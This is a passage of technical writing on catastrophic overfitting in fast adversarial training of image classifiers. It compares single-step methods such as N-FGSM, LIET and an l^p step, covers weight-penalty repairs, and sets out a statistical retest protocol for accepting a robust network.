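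Several methods are designed to make training with a single attack step safe enough. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the step and doesn't clip the result back to epsilon. GradAlign penalises the network when its gradient changes direction near an image. LIET, from *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, starts from a point other than the clean image and penalises differences between the outputs at that point and at the attacked image.

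Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, change the shape of the step instead. Their perturbation is

δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

where g is the input gradient and ‖g‖_q is the q-th root of the sum of |gᵢ|^q. As p grows without limit, q approaches 1 and the formula becomes FGSM. At p = 2, each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient. For two pixels with gradients of 1 and 0.01, FGSM moves both equally, while p = 3 moves the second a tenth as far as the first.

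The method chooses p separately for each image, using the participation ratio:

PR₁ = (Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ²

This ratio equals the number of pixel values if all the gradients have the same size, and 1 if only one is non-zero. The method chooses a smaller p when the ratio is low. Mehouachi and Jabari argue that catastrophic overfitting occurs when the gradient concentrates in a few pixels but the attack still moves all of them by epsilon. In their plots the ratio drops sharply as the collapse begins, which fits this account but doesn't show whether the concentration causes the collapse or results from it.

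Mehouachi and Jabari tested the method with the code and protocol of *FastAT Benchmark* (Chao Pan and Xin Yao, 2026), which trains over twenty methods on the same networks with the same settings and no extra data. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 (0-to-1 scale), averaged over three seeds. The last three rows are from their own runs, and the rest are the benchmark's published figures.

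| Training method | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack (± standard deviation) | Time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1.00 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 0.95 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 2.81 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 1.31 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 3.48 |
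| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 3.52 |
| l^p step | 82.2% | 52.0% | 46.77% ± 0.14 | 1.02 |
| l^p step, noisy start, consistency term | 78.2% | 56.1% | 49.62% ± 0.18 | 1.42 |
| FGSM step, noisy start, consistency term | 71.1% | 52.5% | 45.96% ± 5.85 | 1.40 |

Reaching 49.62% requires adding a noisy start and a consistency term to the l^p step. The consistency term penalises differences between the outputs at the starting point and at the attacked image. The control in the last row uses the same additions with an FGSM step. On one of its three seeds, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The other two seeds reached 49.34% under AutoAttack, so the l^p step added only about 0.3 points when training stayed stable. The main claim is that the l^p step prevents the collapse, but three seeds are weak evidence for that. If both versions were equally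 likely to collapse, a single collapse in six runs would occur in the control half the time.

Training with the l^p step can also collapse. On CIFAR-100, this happened late in training with the setting chosen for CIFAR-10, and Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a stronger setting for CIFAR-100. They report a clearer benefit on ImageNet at 6/255, where accuracy under 50-step PGD was 0.08% with FGSM fine-tuning and 19.79% with the l^p step.

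The benchmark is only partly independent, because Chao Pan and Xin Yao also helped develop LIET. The scores don't show whether any of these networks infers the label from the perturbation. PGD, FGSM and the l^p step all use the true label in training, and Mehouachi and Jabari report no test in which the perturbation encodes a different label. Preventing the collapse may well reduce leakage, but the tester has to check whether it does.

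Averaging the weights over training raised the PGD-trained network's score by 6 points. A developer who changes the attack and the averaging at the same time therefore can't tell which change improved the result.

### Repairing a collapsed network's weights

Zhao and colleagues liken catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, and they tested two remedies taken from backdoor research. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 16/255 (for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), twice the usual limit.

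In the first approach, the developer waits for the collapse, fine-tunes the network on clean images for one epoch, then resumes FGSM training from random starts. Fine-tuning all the weights raised final accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0% to 34.4%, with clean accuracy of 73.8%. All three runs were stable. Fine-tuning only the first layers failed in all three runs. Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return after fine-tuning, so the developer would have to keep watching for it.

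Their second remedy is the weight penalty that they also tried on unlearnable data, applied throughout training. They found that collapsed networks contain a few weights far from the average for their layer, and suspect that these weights carry the response to the perturbation. For a weight w in a layer whose average absolute weight is w̄, the penalty is

exp(|w − w̄| / (w̄ + α) − 10) · |w − w̄|

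where α is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential factor is about 0.007 for a weight five averages away from w̄ and about 148 for one fifteen averages away, so the penalty falls almost entirely on the outliers.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same with the penalty | 74.8% | 36.2% | 22.7% | 15.7% |
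| FGSM from accumulated perturbations | 82.4% | 13.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| The same with the penalty | 65.3% | 40.1% | 32.7% | 22.2% |

At the end of training, all three runs with the penalty were stable for both methods, while standard weight regularisation hadn't prevented the collapse and clipping the outlying weights had worked only some of the time. The penalty seems to add little training time, since it added about 0.1 minutes to a 15.4-minute run on unlearnable data, without adversarial training.

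The penalty clearly stabilised training in these tests, but robustness was still low. Accuracy was 36.2% under ten-step PGD and only 15.7% under AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues ran the tests themselves and didn't check whether the repaired network follows a wrong encoded label.

A remedy that works in one setting may fail in another. GradAlign collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs at an epsilon of 16/255, but Mehouachi and Jabari, using a larger network and a different training schedule, report 26.2% accuracy for it under 50-step PGD at the same epsilon. The developer should therefore test the remedy on the network, dataset and epsilon they intend to use.

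### The retest

The tester should write down the acceptance rules before seeing any results. The developer needs separate images to choose which saved copy of the network to keep. Under the benchmark protocol, the developer holds back 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this and keeps the copy with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. Choosing by FGSM accuracy could select a leaking or collapsed network. If the tester has already used the test set to choose between remedies, they should compute the final score on fresh images.

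The retest then has five steps.

1. Recompute the predictions and all seven populations from the new network. The old attacked images follow the old network's gradients, so they would test only whether its perturbations transfer.
2. Repeat the original epsilons, including any used in training, and reuse the same random wrong labels.
3. Compare the leak counts before and after retraining as shares of the initially misclassified images, because that group will have changed.
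4. Attack the network with methods it didn't see in training. These should include PGD with more steps and several random starts, PGD with the CW loss, a multi-step least-likely-class attack and AutoAttack. If training never used the true label, FGSM with the true label is also new to the network.
5. Count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly when clean and under every attack.

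That combined score should include the random-label attack. If a network follows a wrong encoded label, the attack has caused an error within the budget, so an attacker could exploit the leak. PGD alone isn't enough. SSAT, a single-step method in the benchmark, scored 51.5% under 50-step PGD but 38.3% under AutoAttack.

To accept one saved network, the tester needs to test only that network thoroughly, but to accept the training method, the developer has to repeat the training with different seeds. Three runs without a collapse are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collapse rate as high as 63%. Five runs lower that limit to 45%, and ten lower it to 26%. Five seeds are a reasonable minimum for a method the developer plans to reuse, and ten are better if training takes little compute. The tester should also check the final weights from each run, since testing only a copy saved before a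 collapse can miss it.

| Check | Result that supports acceptance |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a random wrong label | No higher than on clean images, at every epsilon |
| Leak count | No higher than the number of images that change between two true-label runs with slightly different starts |
| Accuracy under single-step attacks | Below clean accuracy under the true-label attack, and no rise with epsilon |
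| Binarization test | The multi-step attack scores at least 0.95 |
| Accuracy under all attacks combined | Above the minimum set in advance |
| Repeated training | No sudden fall in multi-step accuracy on any seed |

For agreement, the tester should set the largest increase that would be tolerable, such as 0.5 percentage points, and check that the data rule out anything larger. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't justify acceptance, because a small test set could easily miss a leak. Suppose that among 10,000 images, the attack changes the network's prediction to the encoded wrong label on 60 and away from it on 90. Agreement falls by 0.3 points, with a standard error of √150/10,000, or about 0.12 points. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the change in agreement is −0.1 points, which is below the tolerance of 0.5 points, so the network passes.

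If agreement is still too high, the developer should change the training attack again. If agreement is normal but the combined accuracy is too low, the network isn't robust enough, even though it has no visible leak, and the developer needs a stronger training attack. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the better methods in the benchmark reach 48% to 50% accuracy under AutoAttack. If a similar network scores much higher, the developer should recheck the attacks before accepting the result.
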